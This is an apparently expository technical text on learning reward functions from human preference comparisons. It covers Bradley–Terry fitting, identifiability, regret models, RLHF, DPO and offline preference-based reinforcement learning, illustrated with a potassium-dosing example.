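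Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three doses would be exactly as accurate as 0, 0.405 and 1.792. This can be an advantage when only the order matters. Bewley and colleagues replaced the neural network with a decision tree, a set of nested, human-readable rules, and added whichever rule most reduced the number of wrongly predicted preferences. Choosing rules by likelihood took far more computing and was more prone to fitting noise. Their trees, with about 20 final categories, were broadly competitive with neural networks at learning rewards for flying a simulated jet.

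### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Zhu and colleagues worked out how quickly the error shrinks when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If $g_i$ is the true gap in the $i$th comparison and $\hat g_i$ the estimated one, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i-g_i)^2} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ a constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest gap the model allows. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero but only 0.0066 at a gap of 5, because a nearly certain answer reveals little about how large the gap is.

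The left-hand side averages only over pairs that judges compared. A policy may choose an option that hardly appears in those pairs, and Zhu's group built an example with four actions where this happens. In clinical terms, suppose a fast infusion lowers the reward by 1 compared with a slow one, and an extra blood test raises it by 0.1, so the best treatment is a slow infusion with the test. Nearly all the comparisons are between a fast infusion with the test and a fast infusion without it. Only one compares fast with slow, both without the test.

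Under Bradley–Terry, the judge in that one comparison wrongly prefers the fast infusion with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives fast infusions a positive score, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring treatment chooses a fast infusion. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many more comparisons of the test we collect, even as the average error in the gaps goes to zero.

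Their remedy, pessimism, is to consider every reward function reasonably consistent with the answers, rather than only the best-fitting one. The program finds the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to each policy, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. In the infusion example, the comparisons establish the benefit of the test but leave the effect of speed very uncertain. Measured against a slow infusion without the test, both fast treatments therefore get a large penalty, while the slow infusion with the test gets almost none.

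The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and provably no method can improve on that rate in general. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the policy based on maximum likelihood continued to perform poorly, while the pessimistic policy approached the best possible performance.

The example is extreme, since a hospital could ask more clinicians about infusion speed, but with thousands of features it is hard to know which questions are missing. Pessimism also has a drawback, because it can lead to rejecting a good treatment that judges rarely compared. The guarantee requires a linear reward and comparisons that cover the features of the best policy. For nonlinear functions such as neural networks, the bound includes an error that more data does not remove.

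Judgements of single actions by their long-run results are harder still. Zhu's group assume that the judge compares two actions by their values when the best possible treatment follows. The fitted scores then estimate those values, but their margin of error doesn't carry over to values under a different dosing rule. This makes pessimism difficult to apply, which matters to a hospital evaluating a particular rule that may not be the best.

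### When the order is enough

If the only task is to pick the best dose for each patient, the scores only need to put the doses in the right order. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that Bradley–Terry is one choice among several, and propose a simpler one. Their method labels the preferred option in each comparison "won" and the other "lost", then trains any standard classifier to predict the label from each option alone. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the score.

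The classifier's scores depend on which doses are compared with each other, so the method needs well-mixed pairs. In the clinicians' comparisons, 10 mEq won 8 times in 20 and 0 mEq won 4 times in 10. Both won 40 per cent, so the classifier scores them equally, although six clinicians in ten preferred 10 mEq to 0. Bradley–Terry takes into account that 10 mEq was also compared with 20 mEq, which clinicians usually preferred. If the clinicians also compared 20 mEq with 0 ten times and the results matched the predicted 6/7, the winning rates for 20, 10 and 0 mEq would be about 83, 40 and 27 per cent, which is the right order.

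Sun's group tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. They used an existing reward model as the annotator and controlled its error rate. Each learned model then picked the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and the annotator model scored that response. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. This is a fairly strong result for the classifiers because the simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes. The runs did not test other kinds of errors that human annotators may make.

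They also found that comparing responses to different prompts worked better than comparing two responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. Pairs that are far apart in quality produce fewer wrong answers, which helps get the order right. But according to their own theory, pairs that are close together are better for estimating the size of the gaps. Comparing treatments given to different patients may also be much harder for people than for a reward model.

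The size of the gaps between scores matters when a calculation averages over doses, as when a hospital compares two dosing policies by their average reward. Suppose one policy always gives 10 mEq and another gives 0 or 20 with equal probability. With the Bradley–Terry scores, the mixed policy has the higher average, 0.896 to 0.405. Scores of 0, 1 and 1.5 keep the doses in the same order, but the policy that always gives 10 mEq then has the higher average, 1 to 0.75.

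## What do preferences leave undetermined?

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0, 0.405 and 1.792 for 0, 10 and 20 mEq of potassium fit the clinicians' choices, but adding 100 to all three would fit them equally well. You could add a different number to each patient's scores, because no clinician compared a dose for one patient with a dose for another. With 1,622 patients, the comparisons leave 1,622 constants undetermined, one per patient. A neural network will still output particular constants, but they come from its initial weights and regularisation, so a patient whose doses score 8 and 9 isn't necessarily better off than one whose doses score 1 and 2.

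Comparing whole courses of treatment across patients leaves less undetermined, only a constant added to all returns. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step also doesn't affect the comparison when both segments have the same number of steps.

### The unit depends on the judge

The fits so far assumed that every judge is equally consistent. A more general formula has a factor $\beta$ for consistency:

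$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_i - r_j)\big).$$

Suppose 20 mEq has a true expected reward of 0.95 for some patient and 40 mEq has 0.85. Careful clinicians prefer 20 mEq 80% of the time, and hurried ones 60% of the time. With $\beta$ set to 1, the fitted gap is 1.386 for the first group and 0.405 for the second, although the true gap is 0.1 for both. The choices determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, so more comparisons can't separate the two. Observed rewards can set the scale, as a later section explains. But a single scale may not exist, because clinicians are probably more consistent on simple charts than on complicated ones.

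Judges who never err reveal only the order of the options, as Thurstone noticed, and that order may not determine which action is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the gamble would lose 0.5 on average and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so the judge's answers don't determine which action is better.

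The rate at which annotators make errors can be used to infer how far apart two outcomes are in reward, but only if that rate follows the logistic curve, and in theory the inference requires unlimited data.

### Potential-based shaping

A reward is *partially identifiable* if several reward functions would produce the same data, however much data there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies these functions for several kinds of data and examines whether they all lead to the same result in a given use. If they do, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

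One of the changes they study is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It takes any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each state and is zero once the task is over, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state.

Suppose a patient starts with very low potassium and will have three more readings. Each reading in the normal range gives a reward of 1. The right dose raises the level by one grade, from very low to low or from low to in range, and keeps it in range once it gets there. Clinicians give the right dose every time in course A but skip the first dose in course B. Let $\gamma = 1$, and let $\Phi$ be the number of in-range readings the patient could still get with the best dosing, which is 2 at the start.

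| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course A: level | low | in range | in range | |
| Course A: reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Course A: shaped reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Course B: level | very low | low | in range | |
| Course B: reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Course B: shaped reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

After the skipped dose, the best possible number of in-range readings falls from 2 to 1, so the first shaped reward in course B is 0 + 1 − 2 = −1. Over a whole course, every potential is added once and subtracted once, except the starting potential of 2, which is only subtracted, so both totals fall by 2. They still differ by 1, so under Bradley–Terry a judge prefers course A 73 per cent of the time with either reward.

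Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect shaping if $\Phi$ has the same value in every starting state. Comparisons of shorter pieces can detect it. If a judge sees only the first step of each course, the original reward predicts an even split, while the shaped reward predicts that the judge will choose course A 73 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is known, unlimited noisy comparisons of pieces of every length fully determine the reward for every transition that can occur. However, those pieces include an empty trajectory, and it is hard to imagine asking a clinician whether an infusion was better than nothing happening.

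### Which ambiguities matter

Some of these changes affect only the numerical value of a policy, while others can change which policy is best.

| Change to the reward | Comparisons that can't detect it | Best policy | Value of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate constant for each state | Between actions in one state | Same in a one-step problem, may change over several steps | Shifts |
| The same constant at every step | Between segments of equal length | Same if all trajectories are equally long, otherwise may change | Shifts |
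| Potential-based shaping | Between whole trajectories with the same start | Same | Falls by the average of $\Phi$ at the start |
| Multiplication by a positive number | All, if $\beta$ is unknown | Same | Grows or shrinks in proportion |
| A stretch that keeps the order of all returns | All, if the judge never errs | May change if outcomes depend on chance | May change in any way |

Adding a separate constant to the scores in each state becomes dangerous when a task has several steps, because actions then influence which states come next. For example, adding 10 to the score of every dose given at low potassium would reward a policy for keeping patients' potassium low. Adding the same constant at every step causes trouble when a policy can affect how long the task lasts. In one of Knox's grid tasks, each step has a reward of −1 until the vehicle reaches its goal. Adding 2 makes that reward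 +1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, even though the change doesn't affect any comparison of equal-length segments.

In the one-step potassium problem, the missing constants don't affect which policy is better. A policy's probabilities add up to 1 for each patient, so adding a constant to that patient's scores raises every policy's value by the same amount. A hospital could compare two dosing rules for the same patients and tell which is better, as long as the gaps between scores are right and the unit is the same throughout. It would still not know whether the better rule's expected reward is 0.92 or 0.52.

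Finding a good policy is also possible without a zero point when treatment takes many steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning from logged trajectories that carry either a numerical total or a comparison with another trajectory. They proved that in both cases the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the amount of data and $C$ measures how rarely the logs contain what the best policy would do. If the choices follow Bradley–Terry, using comparisons instead of totals adds only a constant factor.

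### Reward or regret?

All of this assumes that a judge compares segments by their *partial return*, the sum of the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. They describe a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

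Their alternative uses the *advantage* of an action, which compares it with the best action available:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action value when the best possible policy follows, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest $Q^*$ in that state. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the model of choice becomes

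$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

The shaped rewards in the potassium example are advantages. Skipping the first dose has an advantage of −1, and every other action has 0. A clinician who sees only the first step of each course is indifferent under the partial-return model but leans towards course A under the regret model.

The two models agree over the whole course. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses an identity for problems in which nothing depends on chance. Regrouping its terms shows that the total reward equals the best total possible from the start plus the sum of the advantages. For course B, that is 2 − 1 = 1. The models therefore make the same prediction in such problems when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end.

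When chance affects the outcome, regret measures the quality of the decision and excludes luck. Buying a losing lottery ticket has the same regret as buying a winning one. This may suit a review of clinical decisions, but a clinician who judges which patient did better is comparing outcomes, which include luck.

Knox's group tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects first learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid, with the rewards described as dollars. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing subjects who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

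The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave the subjects' actual answers a typical probability of about 57 per cent, and the partial return model about 54 per cent. Regret was better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Part of the loss was unavoidable because subjects could also answer "same". Stronger evidence for regret is that people still tended to prefer routes that improved the van's position when the difference in partial return was held fixed.

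The researchers also learned rewards from these answers. When they split the data into 20 to 100 small training sets, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did. But the researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the partial-return model, which did worse than random driving without them. The task also involved no chance, so the experiment couldn't show whether people were judging the decisions or where the van ended up.

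### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the partial-return formula could have worked so well even if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret models both add up one number per step and put the totals into the same logistic function. When choices follow regret, the usual procedure therefore fits advantages, which its users mistake for rewards.

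With exact advantages, this mistake doesn't change the best policy, because no course of action can total more than 0 and only a policy that always takes a best action reaches 0. Training may even be faster, since a bad action is penalised immediately, as the skipped dose was. In fact, no reinforcement learning is needed, as a program can take the highest-scoring action in each state.

Fitted advantages contain errors, so the highest score in a state may not be exactly 0. A policy that treats the scores as rewards can then circle forever through a loop with a positive total, or rush to finish the task when every loop has a negative total. Treating the scores as rewards performed differently from taking the highest-scoring action in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the sign of the best loop's total predicted which method did better. Extending the compared segments past the end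 of the task with zero-reward steps moved the highest scores closer to 0 but did not remove the problem.

The equivalence also holds only for the best policy, and only in the setting where people gave their judgements. If the rewards are exact advantages, a policy's value measures how far it falls short of the best policy. We can still use this value to rank two dosing rules on the same patients, but not to tell how well those patients would do. Advantages also depend on how the environment responds. A large dose may be a good choice on a ward that tests blood every four hours and a bad one where tests are daily, even though the aim is the same. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on the next state, anything computed from action values can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment behaves differently.

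For language models, the two readings usually lead to the same computation, because the judge compares single replies and training treats each reply as a one-step problem. Knox and colleagues argue that regret better justifies this one-step treatment in longer conversations, where a true reward would have to count later turns. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also favours regret, on the grounds that people judge a reply against better ones they can imagine.

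### When the judge is wrong about the world

The regret model assumes that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, see this as its main weakness, since one reason to build such systems is to make decisions that people can't make well. They imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure and prefers that it move left, wrongly believing that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. A program that is given the grid's true layout and assumes that the person judges advantages correctly will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

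Their own model adds the judge's estimate of future reward to the partial return:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The program fits both $r$ and $V$ to the choices, and $V$ may be wrong about the world. The mistaken belief shows up as a high $V$ at the left edge, while $r$ still rewards only the treasure. In simulations on a 5 × 5 grid, two judges with the same goal but different beliefs led to the same reward. However, it took roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes fewer comparisons if the trajectories being compared end in the same state, because $V$ cancels.

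Marklund and Van Roy also show that the opposite of Knox's mistake can be serious. Suppose a judge chooses by partial return, but the program treats the choices as based on advantages. In a good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives a reward of zero. Leaving leads to a bad state, where every action gives a reward of -1. The judge compares single steps and prefers leaving, so the program learns that leaving is the best action in the long run.

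### Asking people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways to do this with the delivery task. First, they showed people either the partial return or the regret of each route, with about 40 people per group. Answers moved significantly towards those predicted by whichever measure people saw. This isn't practical for real data collection, because computing either measure requires the reward that the preferences are supposed to reveal.

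Training people is more practical. One group of ten learned to calculate partial return before comparing routes, and another ten learned to calculate regret. Each group followed its assigned model more closely than an untrained group did. When the researchers trained people on the delivery task and tested them on a new one, the effect persisted for partial return but not for regret. They suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. Even so, untrained people in the new task followed the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return followed the partial return model.

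The easiest method was to change the question from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but statistically significant shift in answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on the answers, although the rewards learned from them led to near-optimal driving more often. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, since they seem to treat every answer as independent even though each group had nine people who each gave dozens of answers.

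One version had tunnels that sent the van to random places. The researchers wanted people to consider both the rewards along a route and where it ended, so they asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores where the tunnels happened to send the van. A hospital that wants clinicians to judge how patients fared should therefore test its wording before collecting thousands of answers.

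## How does a learned reward train a policy?

A reinforcement learning program can use a reward model's scores as rewards. Suppose a policy gives a patient 20 or 40 mEq of potassium with equal probability, and the preferences of the careful clinicians from the previous section give 20 mEq a score 1.386 higher than 40 mEq. If we set the score for 40 mEq to zero, the policy's average score is 0.693. A *policy gradient* method raises the probability of actions that score above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. In the simplest version, with a step size of 1, the first update raises the probability of 20 mEq from 0.5 to 0.67, the second raises it to 0.79, and further updates bring it closer to 1. When a treatment has several steps, the program credits each action with the predicted rewards that follow it.

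### The online loop

As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the earlier comparisons didn't cover, so the reward model needs new ones. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The current policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The program cuts short segments out of them and picks pairs to ask about.
3. A person says which segment in each pair is better.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
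5. The policy trains on the new predicted rewards, and the loop returns to step 1.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* scaled this loop up to deep neural networks in 2017. Acting, asking people and refitting the reward ran in parallel, so the policy never waited for an answer. People watched clips of one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. Each refit changes the reward, so the researchers used policy gradient methods, which tolerate such changes fairly well. They asked questions more often early on, halving the rate each time total experience doubled.

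They tested the loop on tasks that already had a hand-written reward, which they hid from the program and used only to measure the result. Many of these tasks end when the robot falls over, so a program could learn that falling is bad without ever seeing a reward. To remove this hint, they made every episode the same length.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the hand-written reward. On one task, a four-legged robot did better with human answers than with the same number of answers computed from the hand-written reward. The instructions had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to help. The evidence is limited because each human experiment was run only once, and one of the researchers gave the answers in two of the tasks.

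Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In Q\*bert the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the real score. An untrained program acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the human judges gave credit for getting closer. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time.

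Repeating the loop was essential. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same volley went on forever.

The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) run the loop on a new robot task without any human comparisons of that task. Their program matches each new pair of trajectories with similar pairs that people compared on other tasks, and copies their answers, giving less weight to doubtful matches. They report that this works as well as or better than training on real human feedback. The method relies on people wanting similar things in both tasks, such as efficient movement and a steady grip.

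### Language models and the penalty for drifting

For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model trained to imitate summaries written by the posters. They then collected large batches of comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model, and trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores only the complete summary.

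The policy doesn't maximise the score alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response that the policy $\pi$ writes, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage of training. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of moving away. (Most papers call it $\beta$, which already stands for a judge's consistency here.)

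The program subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each response. If $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write a summary, that summary loses 0.115 points. According to Stiennon and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. On other kinds of summaries, the scores may be wrong, and the policy may exploit the errors.

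The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two potassium doses, the formula multiplies the starting odds by $e^{1.386/\lambda}$. With even starting odds and $\lambda = 1$, the odds become 4 to 1, and training stops when the probability of 20 mEq reaches 0.8. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it stops at 0.94, and with $\lambda = 2$ at 0.67. A dose that the starting policy never gives stays at zero, however high its score.

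The penalty makes the scale of the scores matter. Without it, multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. The hurried clinicians of the previous section want the same thing as the careful ones, but their answers put 20 mEq ahead by only 0.405, so with the penalty they would produce a policy that gives 20 mEq with probability 0.6. Adding a constant to all the scores for one patient still has no effect on the policy.

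The group trained on a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons between summaries. In 61 per cent of cases, judges preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the learned reward to those the posters had written. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate reached 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but after correcting for length, judges still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time.

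### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\ln Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

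$$\ell=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the judge chose and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The program needs no reinforcement learning and writes no new text during training. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as the PPO procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues.

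The trained policy doesn't provide an independent score. It does contain an implicit reward, $\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and in the potassium example the differences between its rewards are right. If the policy has moved from even odds to 0.8 for 20 mEq, the implicit rewards are 0.470 and −0.916, which differ by 1.386. However, the average implicit reward of the trained policy is $\lambda$ times its divergence from the starting policy, so it is always positive, while the starting policy's average is always negative, whatever the data were. A hospital that used the implicit reward to compare a new dosing rule with the old one would therefore always find the new rule better. It could instead fit a separate reward model to fresh comparisons, which might well score the old rule higher.

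### Learning from fixed records

A hospital can't run the online loop, because step 1 would mean treating patients with a half-trained policy. The offline version uses only existing records. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Judges compare some of the logged segments, and the program fits a reward model to their answers. The program then uses the model to label every step in the records with a reward, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data.

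The main danger is a rare action that looks good by accident. Suppose three reward networks score 40 mEq for some patient at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and 20 mEq at 0.76, 0.75 and 0.74. The average favours 40 mEq, 0.78 to 0.75, but the networks disagree about it because judges hardly ever compared it. Pessimistic algorithms subtract a penalty for such disagreement. One practical version trains the policy on

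$$\hat r(s,a)-w_R\,u_R(s,a)-w_T\,u_T(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the average score, $u_R$ is the largest disagreement between reward networks, $u_T$ is the corresponding disagreement about what happens next, and the weights $w_R$ and $w_T$ set the degree of caution. With $w_R = 0.5$ and no disagreement about what happens next, 40 mEq falls to 0.61 and 20 mEq only to 0.74.

Another way to be pessimistic is to set up a game. In each round, the algorithm that Ren and Xie analyse looks for a reward and a value function that fit the comparisons and logged transitions reasonably well but make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the logged actions. The policy then shifts towards actions that still have high values. Kang and Oh (2025) use a similar game in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and point out that earlier methods with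 guarantees required computations that are infeasible for neural networks.

Ren and Xie's guarantee for comparisons requires logs that cover what the best policy would do. They also work out how many more trajectories are needed without a reward at each step. With one numerical total per trajectory, the number needed grows with $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this. With a reward at every step, the known lower limit grows only with $H^3$. The $H^4$ proof doesn't cover comparisons, but they presumably can't be easier to learn from than totals.

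All of this assumes that the value of a trajectory is a sum over its steps. If a course of treatment counts as a success only when every reading is in range, and the records show only success or failure, the number of trajectories needed can grow with $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. $2^H$ is about a thousand for ten steps and a million for twenty.

The two guarantees also define coverage differently. Ren and Xie measure it at each step, while Kang and Oh measure it over whole courses of treatment. Suppose each logged course has ten steps, with one of two doses chosen by coin flip at each step. The dose has no effect on the next state, and the best policy always gives the larger one. At each step, the best policy gives the larger dose twice as often as it appears in the logs, so coverage is good by Ren and Xie's measure. But coverage is poor by Kang and Oh's measure, because only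 about one in 1,024 logged courses has the larger dose at every step. Kang and Oh cite an earlier proof that their stricter condition is necessary. Ren and Xie can probably avoid it because they require a trajectory's reward to be a sum over steps, which the earlier work did not.

A hospital can't use either guarantee to decide how many comparisons to collect. Kang and Oh's bound, like the one from Zhu's group, depends on how flat the logistic curve is at the largest possible difference in returns. If that difference rises from 1 to 5, the bound on the number of comparisons grows almost 900-fold at the same accuracy. The constant factor in Ren and Xie's result also depends on the range of returns.

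### How well the offline methods work

Benchmarks for offline methods can be misleading because cautious algorithms stay close to the logged behaviour. If that behaviour was good, these algorithms may do well even with a completely wrong reward. Kang and Oh chose their main datasets to avoid this problem, as did Yang's group.

Kang and Oh tested their game on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons computed from the true reward. Its average rank among five methods was 2.1, barely ahead of the ordinary pipeline at 2.3, but the results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, the game succeeded at pressing a button 54 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for the pipeline, but at sweeping it succeeded only 27 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for the pipeline. The method with the guarantee is competitive, but one would need to try both on a new task before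 recommending it.

Yang and colleagues used harder data, the logs of programs that had explored without any goal. On 16 simulated movement tasks with 2,000 computed comparisons each, the best method with a reward model averaged about 375 points out of about 1,000. Their method, which doesn't fit a reward model, averaged 701. It first learns from the logs, without any reward, what different behaviours tend to lead to. It then uses the comparisons to search directly for the behaviour that judges prefer.

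Much of the gain came from the first stage, so this is a weaker argument against reward models than it looks. On the four tasks with a running cheetah, the best average was 313 for earlier methods with a reward model, 537 when Yang's group combined their first stage with a reward model, and 622 when they left the reward model out. On the four-legged robot the figures were 631, 714 and 847, so there leaving out the reward model added more than the first stage did. They also tried three datasets with real human comparisons. A reward-model method called LiRE scored 70 per cent to their 71 at pressing a button, but did very badly at handling a pen.

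Better preferences can't make up for a lack of relevant data. In one task, a point had to move to the bottom right corner of a square, but the logs contained few visits to that corner. No preference method scored above 78, and even methods that received the true reward scored no higher than 236.

### Asking about simulated treatment

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) proposes Sim-OPRL, an algorithm in which judges compare simulated trajectories instead of recorded ones. It learns a transition model from the records and finds the policies that would be best under some reward consistent with the judges' answers so far. It then simulates the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain and shows the results to a judge. The simulations avoid situations that the records cover poorly, since the transition model is unreliable there.

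This requires fewer questions because the judge only sees courses of treatment that a good policy might produce. A program that picks pairs from the records may use many questions on the details of bad treatment. In a simulator of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed about 225 comparisons to get within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while choosing the most uncertain pairs from the records took 642. A method that could try out policies in the simulator itself needed only 75, which shows how much the number of comparisons depends on having a good transition model.

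According to Pace and colleagues, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon-\epsilon_T)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the accepted shortfall and $\epsilon_T$ is the part due to errors in the transition model. If those errors account for 10 points, aiming for a shortfall of 15 instead of 20 takes four times as many comparisons. A shortfall below 10 is possible, but the guarantee doesn't cover it for any number of comparisons.

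This division of labour is attractive for a hospital because clinicians say which outcomes they want, and the effect of each dose is estimated from the records. Using simulated courses of treatment also avoids showing real patients' data to outside experts. But all the experiments ran in simulators, so they don't test whether clinicians can judge a simulated course as reliably as a real one.

### Human preferences among other rewards today

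Reward models fitted to human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward for language models. *RubricHub* (2026) describes them and direct preference optimisation as the early approach. Researchers then added *verifiable rewards*, which a program can check, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. These rewards need no judge, but they only work where there is a clear right answer. Even then, someone has to decide what else should count, such as style, consistency and length, which are the examples *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives, citing 2026 work by Microsoft's AI team and Xiaomi.

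For open-ended tasks, many recent systems use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Suppose a rubric for a question about potassium tablets gives a reply 0.5 for warning people with kidney disease, 0.3 for giving the normal range and 0.2 for using plain language. A plainly written reply that includes the warning but not the range would score 0.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone.

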